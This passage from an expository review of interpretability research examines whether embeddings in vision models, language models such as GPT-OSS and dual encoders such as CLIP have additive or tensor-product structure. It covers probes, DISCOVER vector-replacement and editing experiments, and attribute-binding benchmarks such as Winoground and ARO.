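Kutluozen and colleagues then tested vision models, including DINOv3, on drawings of people and animals in known positions. A probe recovered the positions from DINOv3's embeddings with an R² of 0.88. The R² for an untrained copy was 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. Predicting the embeddings from the positions gave an R² of 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Training had clearly organised the embedding partly around the positions, but most of the embedding's variation was not linearly related to them.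 When a probe was trained on one drawing style and tested on another, its average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. No one has yet published these measurements for text models.

An embedding can be additive even if its reverse R² is low. If an embedding were an exact sum of a hundred independent concepts of equal size, each would account for only 1% of the variance. Reverse R² measures how much of the embedding a concept takes up, not whether the concept has a fixed vector. It still helps interpret the image survey by Uselis and colleagues, whose figure of about one half describes only the directions that linear probes used, not the whole embedding.

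Linear probes can also fail on embeddings that are linear. A network may store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each concept then has its own fixed vector, but a linear probe may fail to separate it from the others. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

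A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The untrained copy of DINOv3 is an extreme example. Its embeddings held a good deal of information about where the people stood, but the network had not been trained to use it. To find out whether a network relies on some structure in its vectors, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the output changes.

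## Replacing a network's vectors with an explicit structure of roles and fillers

Adding up fixed word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same result. Language models distinguish the two sentences, so if their vectors have a regular structure, it must record which word is in which position. Paul Smolensky described a way to do this in 1987. McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks that weren't designed to do this learn something equivalent in training. They calculated vectors from Smolensky's formula, put them into a network in place of its own vectors, and checked whether it still gave the right answers.

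### Multiplying words by positions

Smolensky's tensor product representation divides a structure into roles and fillers. A role is a position, such as subject or third item in a list, and a filler is whatever occupies it. Every role and every filler has its own fixed vector. To combine a filler with its role, we multiply each entry of the filler's vector by each entry of the role's vector, which gives a matrix. We then add the matrices for all the pairs.

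For example, take cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and leave out the verb. The table lists each matrix row by row.

| Sentence | Subject's matrix | Object's matrix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |

The two sentences now have different representations. Multiplying a sentence's matrix by a role vector, an operation called unbinding, recovers the filler of that role. For "cats chase dogs", multiplying by the subject vector gives (1×1 + 0×0, 0×1 + 1×0) = (1, 0), the vector for "cats". For "dogs chase cats", it gives (0×1 + 1×0, 1×1 + 0×0) = (0, 1), the vector for "dogs".

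This works because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If the object vector were (1, 1), "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. Multiplying by (1, −1) would still give "cats", because this vector has a dot product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that every role has such an unbinding vector as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

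*Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) explains that the matrix for a whole sentence can fill a role in a larger structure, so the scheme can also represent "birds know that cats chase dogs". *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes the scheme as an early answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but notes that the matrices are much larger than the vectors they come from. A filler vector of 100 numbers and a role vector of 50 produce a matrix of 5,000 numbers.

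A network's vectors have a fixed length, so McCoy and colleagues add a linear step that turns the matrix into a vector of the right size:

vector of the whole = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

Here f₁ is the first filler, r₁ is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. W allows for networks that store the same structure in a rotated or stretched form.

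This formula is closer to those in the embedding studies than it looks. For any one role, W(f ⊗ r) is just some matrix multiplied by f, so we can write the vector for "cats chase dogs" as

M₁ *cats* + M₂ *chase* + M₃ *dogs* + b

with one matrix for subjects, one for verbs and one for objects. The ridge regression that best predicted the vectors of compound words has the same form, with "first half" and "second half" as the roles, although there the word vectors came from the network and here the fit chooses them. The formula is therefore an additive decomposition whose parts are words in positions. It also makes a further claim, that "cats" as subject and "cats" as object come from one shared vector for "cats".

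### Swapping out an encoder

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. An early version appeared in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018), a study of recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time. The simplest example is a network that reverses lists of letters.

1. Train the network. Its encoder turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q.
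2. Choose a role scheme, which is a guess about the positions that the network distinguishes.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
4. For new lists, give the decoder the formula's vector in place of the encoder's, and count how often it produces the whole list correctly.

The decoder has never been trained on the formula's vectors, so it can succeed only if those vectors match the encoder's in the properties the decoder uses. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes on lists of up to six letters.

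| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it and two after | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | in the list | 1 |

They trained ten copies of the reversing network. With bidirectional roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense for a network that has to output the last letter first. In networks that copied lists, the pattern was broadly the opposite.

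The result held for other network designs and tasks. McCoy and colleagues tested four kinds of network, including transformers, on copying, reversing and interleaving (turning Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z). With bidirectional roles, the average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the other. The bag of words always failed on these tasks. It did much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, so the method doesn't find positions in every network. More adjustable numbers also don't by themselves make a scheme more accurate, because the 729 neighbour roles always did worse than the 21 bidirectional ones on copying, reversing and interleaving.

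A network can remain perfectly accurate after such a swap even when the formula fits its vectors imperfectly. Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on lists of six numbers. For a recurrent network that reversed the lists, the formula accounted for 83% of the variation in the encoder's vectors, yet the decoder got every list right from the formula's vectors. The missing 17% evidently contained nothing the decoder needed. The embedding studies mostly rely on measures of fit such as R², which can be mediocre even when the formula captures everything the rest of the network uses. A high R² can also mislead, since the small part of the variation that the formula misses might carry something essential.

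### Sentence vectors at the full stop

A large language model has no single encoder vector, because each layer produces one vector per token. McCoy and colleagues therefore examined the vector at the full stop, which in a left-to-right model is the first position where the whole sentence is available. They used five layers from each of seven models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters.

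First, they trained separate decoders to reconstruct the preceding text, word for word, from the full stop's vector alone. The decoders were always right for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". They usually got more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly right, and more than half of a set of longer sentences that included passives and subordinate clauses.

McCoy and colleagues then fed vectors calculated from the formula to the same decoders. For simple sentences, with subject, verb and object as the roles, the decoders again made no mistakes. For lists, they did about as well with bidirectional roles as with the real vectors. They did substantially worse with roles based on the preceding word, although there were 301 of these and only 12 bidirectional roles.

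For the longer sentences, bidirectional roles clearly beat syntactic ones, which describe a word's place in the grammatical structure. This may have been because the decoders had to output the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Bidirectional roles still did better. The full stop's vector seems to contain mainly the words in order, from which a decoder can work out the grammar.

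Zhang and McCoy measured R² on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef". It was 0.64 to 0.74 for the last-layer vectors at the full stop in three language models, and 0.90 to 0.94 for three models built to produce sentence embeddings. Both ranges are well above the 0.4 to 0.6 found in the survey of image models. But only three words vary in these sentences, so the vectors have little else to represent.

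Embeddings can also contain more information about roles than the cosine similarities in James Fodor and colleagues' test suggested. Zhang and McCoy's linear probes identified the subject and object with at least 96% accuracy in two embedding models.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

The decoders for the full stops were new networks, so their success does not show that the language models use this structure. To test whether one of them does, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b uses to solve problems.

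They gave it six tasks. The first was arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3, the second was choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, and the third was predicting the output of a short Python program. The other three were putting a sentence into the passive, changing it from past to present tense, and turning it into a yes-or-no question. GPT-OSS normally scored 76% on the logic problems, 94% on the passives and over 96% on the rest.

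Each prompt began with the same instructions and worked examples, and McCoy and colleagues kept the model's own vectors for that part. From the first token that could differ between problems onward, they replaced every vector in all 25 layers with one from the formula. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the replacements.

They tried role schemes in which a token's vector contains only that token, and others in which it also contains all the tokens before it. One scheme did best on all six tasks. In this scheme, each vector contains its own token and every earlier one, and the role of each combines two positions: that of the earlier token and that of the current token. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains three pairs:

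- "The", with the role "subject's article, at the verb"
- "spy", with the role "subject noun, at the verb"
- "helped", with the role "verb, at the verb".

The positions were specific to the task, such as "second element of the list y" for the Python problems. With these positions as roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well on the formula's vectors as on its own. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

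This suggests how stable parts could coexist with vectors that depend on context. The vector at "poet" is contextual because it changes when "chef" replaces "spy" earlier in the sentence, but in the formula this change comes from one term of a sum. Within a layer, "spy" has the same filler vector in every sentence, and swapping it for "chef" shifts the vector at "poet" by the same amount whatever the verb is.

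Attention does not guarantee this regularity. In the toy example with "river bank", inserting "old" reduced the contribution of "river". Under the best scheme for GPT-OSS, this cannot happen in the grammatical tasks, because a subject noun has the same role whether or not an adjective precedes it. The real contributions in GPT-OSS probably vary somewhat, but the experiment shows that the model does not need this variation to perform these tasks.

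### Editing one part of the structure

Because the formula is a sum, it predicts how to change one part of a structure and leave the rest alone. To turn the vector for Q M Z into one for Q M U, subtract the term for "Z as third" and add the term for "U as third":

network's vector for Q M Z − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third) ≈ network's vector for Q M U

The vector on the left comes from the network, and the two adjustments come from the formula. Edits of this kind worked almost perfectly in the letter networks. For the vectors at full stops in the seven language models, the decoders reconstructed the edited text nearly as accurately as unedited text.

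In GPT-OSS, an edit has to change the vectors at more positions. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet" means adjusting the vectors at "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop, because all five vectors encode "spy". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 0.903.

Some edits replaced a filler. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the Python problems, edits to change which function the program called worked 95% of the time, and edits to change the list it was applied to worked 96% of the time.

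Other edits kept the fillers but changed their roles. One moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", so the model should respond as if the economists were polite. The table gives the success rates for this and similar edits.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
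| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors of the token concerned, without changing the traces it had left in later tokens. This worked almost as well as the full edit for changes of filler, but the success rate dropped substantially for changes of role. So in GPT-OSS, information about which word occurs is mostly in that word's vectors, while information about how the words fit together is spread over the sentence, and an analysis of one token's vector could easily miss it.

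An edit that moves a word might only be changing its place in the word order, not its place in the grammar. To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues compared these changes to the intended output:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

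Both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but the moves differ grammatically. If the model tracked only word order, the edit designed for either sentence should work on the other. In sentences with prepositional phrases like these, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. In sentences with relative clauses, the right edit worked at least 98% of the time, but the wrong one also worked in up to 61% of cases. The edits therefore depend on grammatical structure, though word order still has some influence.

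Zhang and McCoy compared the formula with activation patching, a standard method that copies a vector from one run of a model into another. They used prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". Copying the right vector from a prompt about a linguist makes the model answer "linguist". With the formula, they ran the model on only one prompt and calculated the difference that a new subject would make. They did this at every layer and position in three language models. On average, the effect differed from that of real patching by about a thousandth on the scale they used.

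### Shared vectors or a lookup table

A network that gave "cats as subject" and "cats as object" two unrelated vectors would also produce all these results, as long as it added such vectors together. DISCOVER's formula can fit this network even though the network has no shared vector for "cats". If every filler and every role has a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each pair produces a matrix with a single 1 in its own position, and W works as a table that stores an arbitrary vector for each pair.

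McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building an encoder with a random vector for every pair of letter and position. DISCOVER approximated this encoder well on pairs used in the fitting, but failed completely on pairs withheld from the fitting. It did handle withheld pairs for another encoder, which they built from the tensor product formula.

They therefore repeated the main experiments with some pairs withheld. For example, none of the letter lists used for fitting started with A, though A appeared in other positions. They then used the formula to produce a vector for a list starting with A.

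The baseline for this test is fairly demanding. Suppose a list of six letters contains three withheld pairs. Even if the network's vectors for pairs had nothing in common, the decoder could still place the other three letters correctly and might identify which three letters remained. Ordering those three at random would be right one time in six, because there are 3! = 6 possible orders. In general, the baseline is 1/n! for n withheld pairs, which is 50% for two pairs but less than 1% for five.

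When several pairs were withheld, all the networks clearly beat the baseline except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the transformers that interleaved letters.

The result often depends on an extra term in the fitting that penalises the use of many dimensions for the filler and role vectors. This discourages storing each pair separately. McCoy and colleagues set the penalty's strength using one group of withheld pairs and ran the final test on another. For vectors taken at full stops in three language models, with five pairs withheld, accuracy on the first group was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The next table gives the corresponding figures for GPT-OSS with two pairs withheld, where the baseline is 50%.

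| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Logic | 79% | 94% |
| Python programs | 93% | 100% |
| Passives | 100% | 100% |
| Change of tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

The penalty changes only the formula, not the network's vectors, so the shared structure it reveals was already in those vectors. If the network's vector for "A in first place" had no connection with its vectors for A in other places, no penalty could help the formula to find it.

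Arithmetic does less well even with the penalty, and McCoy and colleagues do not explain why. The small number of fillers may be part of the reason. There are only ten digits, and the fit excluded three of them in each position, whereas the grammatical tasks have dozens of nouns. GPT-OSS may also store numbers less regularly than words.

The networks had been trained on the withheld pairs, so the test shows that vectors for familiar combinations share parts. It does not show that a network can handle new combinations.

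Zhang and McCoy found another sign that roles share filler vectors. Unbinding is linear, so a fitted formula gives a linear probe for each role without further training, and all these probes use the same filler vectors. For the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the calculated probes were at least 99.8% accurate for subjects, verbs and objects, as good as trained ones. For ModernBERT, the calculated probe for subjects reached 90%, and the trained one 99%. The calculated probes also tended to be weak where the trained ones were. In one recurrent network that reversed lists, a trained probe identified the first number only 59% of the time. Yet when the network's decoder was given the formula's vectors, it got 99.96% of whole lists right, so the probe's accuracy was a poor measure of what the vector contained.

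A separate group reached a similar conclusion about a transformer trained on the moves of Othello games without ever being shown the board. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares (empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent) from the model's vectors. That takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with a vector for each square and a vector for each state, combined by multiplication. Their probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. When they used it to change a square's state inside the model, the model's predicted moves became almost exactly the legal moves for the altered board, even after several changes at once.

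Lee and colleagues suggest that the linear directions found in many other models may be projections of a richer structure like this. They have some evidence for sharing, but it is modest. Two numbers are enough to distinguish three states, so even unrelated probes need only 64 × 2 = 128 directions, compared with 52 × 2 = 104 for the compact probe.

### What the experimenters supply

DISCOVER must be given the roles. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues wrote a separate procedure for each task to assign them, using their own knowledge of arithmetic, Python and grammar. They did this so they could study how a network represents positions without also having to work out which positions it represents. Paul Soulos and colleagues had used a version in 2020 that learned its own roles, but only on recurrent networks with a much simpler task.

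The experiments establish that some structure of roles and fillers is adequate, but not which one the network has. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also succeed on a network that counts only from the left. The best scheme for GPT-OSS has up to 3,771 roles, and the model may use far fewer distinctions. The number of roles doesn't fully explain the scheme's success, though, because on the logic problems it had 1,772 roles and beat a scheme based on word order that had 1,956.

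McCoy and colleagues describe the result as replacing the network's processing of the input with a single interpretable equation. The equation is short, but W contains 14.4 million fitted numbers in each of the 25 layers, because the filler vectors have 100 numbers, the role vectors 50 and the network's vectors 2,880. The tests used problems that were not in the fitting data, so the results do not just reflect memorised answers. Still, the equation explains a particular vector's values mostly in terms of roles and fillers, and W remains as opaque as any other learned matrix.

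The test material was also very regular. The sentences came from small sets of grammatical rules, and in the withheld-pair tests on the grammatical tasks they all followed one template. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could solve any of the six tasks perfectly. The experiments did not include the idioms, ambiguous words and pronouns found in ordinary text, where a fixed filler vector for each word is least plausible. The 2018 paper had already warned that the usual ways of training sentence embeddings might not produce robust structure, so success on lists does not automatically carry over to natural text.

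The results also don't show that networks multiply vectors the way the formula does. Several other schemes for storing structures in vectors are special cases of the same formula once W is included, so DISCOVER can't be used to distinguish them. How a network produces such vectors is a separate question. McCoy and colleagues compare this distinction to the difference between describing a feather and explaining how feathers grow.

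*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) addresses that question by identifying three steps in how language models continue abstract patterns. Attention heads in early layers convert tokens into variables based on the relations between those tokens. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers retrieve the token that this variable stands for. This is a plausible example of how a network might process roles and fillers, but it does not yet explain how GPT-OSS builds the vectors that the formula describes.

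### Symbols that are only approximate

At the full stops of longer sentences, decoders unexpectedly did better on the formula's vectors than on the model's own, which they had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's.

McCoy and colleagues attribute this to irregularities in the real vectors, which follow the structure of roles and fillers imperfectly. The decoder learns to use that structure because it is the best guide to the sentence, but the irregularities sometimes cause errors. The formula's vectors have the same structure without the irregularities, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes with them.

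That seems right as an account of the decoder. The formula also has an advantage over the language model, because it receives the correct words and their positions as input. A real vector may have lost some of this information or mixed it with other information. Some of what makes decoding harder could be useful to GPT-OSS, for instance in predicting how the next sentence begins. So the gap between 71% and 96% shows that the real vectors differ from the formula in ways that hinder reconstruction, but not that these differences are errors in how the model represents text for its own task.

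This gap, and the fact that the edits usually but not always worked, lead McCoy and colleagues to conclude that networks contain symbols only approximately. Smolensky proposed this position, which they call limitivism, in 1988. On this view, a network approaches a symbol system in some limit but never quite becomes one. This contradicts both the claim that the success of networks makes symbols unnecessary and the claim that successful networks simply implement a symbol system.

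The evidence from the edits is weaker than it looks, because some edits would fail even in a network with exact symbols if the roles the experimenters chose were slightly wrong or the fit was slightly inaccurate. The position is also hard to test as stated, because McCoy and colleagues don't specify which limit they mean, which could be more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision or less noise. If they mean more training, the gap between real and idealised vectors should shrink as a model learns, and researchers could check this on models whose developers save copies during training.

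Supporters of the older connectionist view can accept most of the findings. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people learn to manipulate symbols through effort rather than being born doing so, and that both people and networks can internalise approximations of symbol systems by using them. On this view, the strength of networks is their flexibility, which lets them learn irregular patterns as well as regular ones. McCoy and colleagues also think that departures from exact symbols may be useful, since much of language doesn't follow neat rules. They add, following Griffiths and colleagues, that the structure they found may depend on training data from people who already use symbols.

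Researchers still disagree about whether roles and fillers explain how these models work. McCoy and colleagues hold that they belong in any good account, because replacing and editing them has predictable effects. A connectionist can reply that roles and fillers describe what a flexible learner does when its task happens to be regular. The six tasks given to GPT-OSS cannot distinguish these views, because the tasks are perfectly regular and both views predict vectors that look like symbols in that case.

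## Image and caption embeddings and the matching of attributes to objects

GPT-OSS spreads information about which adjective goes with which noun across the vectors of several words, and its later layers can process those vectors further. A dual-encoder model such as CLIP is much more limited because it encodes a photograph as one vector and a caption as another, then compares them with a single dot product.

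Adding up the vectors of the objects in a scene can erase the information about which colour goes with which shape. Suppose each object's vector lists its colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and then its shape (1 for cube, −1 for sphere). A red cube (1, 1) and a blue sphere (−1, −1) add up to (0, 0). A blue cube (−1, 1) and a red sphere (1, −1) also add up to (0, 0), so no caption can match one scene better than the other.

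The problem disappears if each object's vector has a third entry, the product of the first two.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Colour × shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue sphere | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| blue cube | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| red sphere | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The first scene is now (0, 0, 2) and the second is (0, 0, −2). Both are still sums of object vectors, but an object's vector is no longer the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, because changing blue to red adds (2, 0, 2) to a cube and (2, 0, −2) to a sphere. CLIP resembles this scheme more than the earlier one, although its image encoder and text encoder store the equivalent of the third entry in different ways.

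### Tests with swapped captions

The *Winoground* test (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) made the problem well known. It has 400 hand-made examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and its reverse, with the cart in the tree. The text score counts the examples where a model picks the right caption for both images, and the image score counts those where it picks the right image for both captions. The group score counts the examples where it does both.

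| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

A model can score below chance if it rates the same image as the better match for both captions. This seems to have happened often. Most of the models had a group score of zero on pairs of photographs from the same series.

Winoground is small, and some of its examples need common sense as well as binding. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. One part asks a model to choose between a caption such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same caption with its two adjectives swapped. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other models, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88% and 87%.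 Even these scores may overstate how well the models match attributes to objects, since a model can reject "the open cat" without using the picture. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses wrong captions that are fluent and make sense.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also explained why the problem had gone unnoticed. The usual test was retrieval, in which a model picks the caption for an image from a large collection, and most models did almost as well when the words of every caption were shuffled. A collection rarely contains two captions with the same words and different meanings, so a model can find the right one from the words alone. CLIP's training is also a form of retrieval, so it does little to teach the model how the words are combined.

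In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) calculated how little training rewards a model for binding attributes to objects. Suppose that a fraction π of the wrong captions in training use the same words as the right one, paired differently. A model that ignores pairing can only guess on these, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its loss each time. On all other captions it can do practically as well as a model that binds. Binding can therefore reduce the average loss by at most about 0.69π. If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a swap, the reduction is at most 0.00007, which is easily lost among the other things training can improve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed raising π by adding captions with rearranged words. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scores 75% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, against 62% for CLIP.

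More recent results depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the group score is too strict and propose counting an example as correct when the two right pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones. For example, if the right pairings score 0.30 and 0.29, and the wrong ones score 0.31 (image 1 with caption 2) and 0.27, the model fails under the group score because image 1 is closer to caption 2 than to caption 1. It passes under the new rule because the right pairings total 0.59 and the wrong ones 0.58.

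| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Image 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

For a dual encoder with image vectors i₁ and i₂ and caption vectors t₁ and t₂, the new rule amounts to

(i₁ − i₂) · (t₁ − t₂) > 0

so a general preference for one caption or one image cancels out. The change has a large effect. A small version of SigLIP goes from 10 to 67 on Winoground and from 30 to 88 on ColorSwap, whose captions swap colour words. GPT-4.1, a generative model from April 2025 that processes image and caption together, goes from 70 to 91 on Winoground.

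Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 surpasses the human score of 85.5 under the new rule. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the human score comes from the old rule, with people who judged one image and one caption at a time, and guessing is right half the time under the new rule but only one time in six under the old one. Under the old rule, GPT-4.1 was still some way behind people, though far ahead of SigLIP. SigLIP's score of 88 on ColorSwap, where guessing gives 50, is more informative about binding. It means that SigLIP's image and caption vectors share some information about which colour belongs to which object, but larger, irrelevant differences usually mask it.

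### Binding within images and within captions

A low matching score could mean that the embeddings lack information about binding, or that images and captions encode it differently. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, distinguished between these possibilities using rendered scenes of two coloured shapes (CLEVR) or two coloured animals (PUG:SPARE). They first had CLIP choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. They then trained separate linear probes on the image and caption embeddings to predict the colour of a particular object, such as the cube.

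| Dataset | Choosing the right caption | Probe on images | Probe on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Guessing | 50% | 12% | 12% |

So each embedding encodes which attributes belong to which objects, but comparing the two embeddings does not recover this information. The contrast is partly due to the probes' own abilities. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, far above chance. Probes on CLIP's caption embeddings therefore scored 15 points above the control, a much smaller margin than the table suggests.

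They also tested visual search, in which a linear classifier had to detect whether an image of many green spheres and red cubes also contained a single red sphere. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching the image to captions did no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence for binding than it seems. If every other object is a green sphere or a red cube, the scene has as many red objects as cubes, and adding a red sphere gives it one more red object than cubes. A linear classifier could pick up that difference from an embedding that merely counted colours and shapes.

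The most direct evidence comes from a repair. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied each caption vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the image:

score = image · (A × caption)

Training only the matrix A, on correct and swapped captions, raised accuracy from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. No matrix can separate two captions with identical vectors, so the caption vectors must already have contained information about which attribute belonged to which object. The gains were smaller on photographs. The score for SugarCrepe's swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%, about level with NegCLIP, and accuracy on ARO's attribute test rose from 63% to 69%. The model also became slightly worse at classifying single objects.

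The repair doesn't show that images and captions follow a common rule for combining colour and shape. CLEVR's eight colours and three shapes give only 24 combinations, and a 768-by-768 matrix can map 24 linearly independent caption vectors to any 24 image vectors, as a lookup table would. To find out whether there is a rule, researchers have to examine how the vectors are built and test the matrix on objects left out of the fit.

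### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, did both. Uselis and Oh also worked on the earlier proof about sums with perpendicular shifts, which left binding aside. The new paper defines two abilities separately:

- Concept recognition: every value present in the scene, such as "red" or "cube", has a higher score than every value that is absent.
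- Object recognition: every object present, such as "red cube", has a higher score than every combination that is absent.

A model binds if it has both abilities. In the example at the start, the two-entry vectors support only concept recognition, while the three-entry vectors also support object recognition. The scene (0, 0, 2) has a dot product of 2 with the red cube and with the blue sphere, and −2 with the blue cube and the red sphere.

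To test whether CLIP's scene vectors are sums of object vectors, Uselis and colleagues estimated the vector for "red cube" by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain one. They also computed a separate average for each position of the object in the scene, such as first or second in the caption. The table gives the R² of the sums without and with this separation by position.

| Embeddings | CLIP | Untrained network |
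|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.47 / 0.69 |
| PUG:SPARE images | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.53 |

These figures are not comparable with the lower ones, 0.4 to 0.6, in the survey of image models, because the survey rescaled the embeddings first. The untrained network is a better baseline, and CLIP scores clearly higher than it does. With three objects in a scene, R² was still 0.86 for captions and 0.72 for CLEVR images.

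If scenes are sums, then subtracting one object's vector and adding another's should produce the vector of the altered scene:

edited vector = scene − red cube + green cube

For CLEVR images, the real embedding nearest to the edited vector was almost always that of the intended scene. This was still true 97% of the time when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects, so an object seems to contribute much the same vector whether it appears alone or with others.

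These results are for scenes whose two objects differ in both colour and shape. When the objects shared a colour or shape, as in a red cube with a red sphere, the success rate dropped from 100% to 38% on CLEVR and from 99% to 14% on flat versions of the same shapes. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the two objects' vectors overlap, which makes it hard to remove one without disturbing the other. But overlap alone can't explain the failures, because if the scene's vector were exactly the sum of the two object vectors, subtracting one would leave the other intact, however similar they were. The vectors for scenes with a repeated colour or shape must therefore depart from the sum. PUG:SPARE contains no such scenes.

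All the scenes are artificial, because no collection of real photographs covers every combination. The closest to real photographs are 625 pictures from a Google image generator, which show pairs of everyday objects such as a striped mug next to a floral umbrella. For these pictures, the sum of two object vectors was closest to the right picture 54% of the time, and edits worked 68% of the time. Guessing would succeed about once in 600 tries, so the additive structure isn't confined to coloured blocks, but it is much less exact in more varied pictures.

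### Why an object does not split the same way

Object vectors are to a large extent sums of a colour vector and a shape vector. For captions, adding up the vectors for the colours and shapes in a scene gave an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for adding up the object vectors. For PUG:SPARE images with positions, the figures were 0.71 and 0.84. The modest share of variation that only the object vectors explain contains the information about which colour belongs to which shape.

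Uselis and colleagues showed this by subtracting parts of the embeddings and training new linear probes on what was left.

| Subtracted from the embedding | Captions: values | Captions: objects | Images: values | Images: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Colour and shape vectors | 6% | 99% | 5% | 85% |
| Object vectors | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

Subtracting the vectors of the wrong objects, as a control, had little effect. The toy vectors show how the result in the second row is possible, even though anyone who knows that a scene contains a red cube also knows that it contains something red. Once the colour and shape entries are removed, only the product is left, which is 1 for a red cube and −1 for a red sphere. The product averages zero over the red objects and also over the blue ones, so a linear readout can't use it to detect "red". With only two colours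 and two shapes, the product can't distinguish a red cube from a blue sphere either. But with the 12 colours and 8 animals of PUG:SPARE, what remains after the subtraction can vary along 11 × 7 = 77 dimensions, enough to identify every object.

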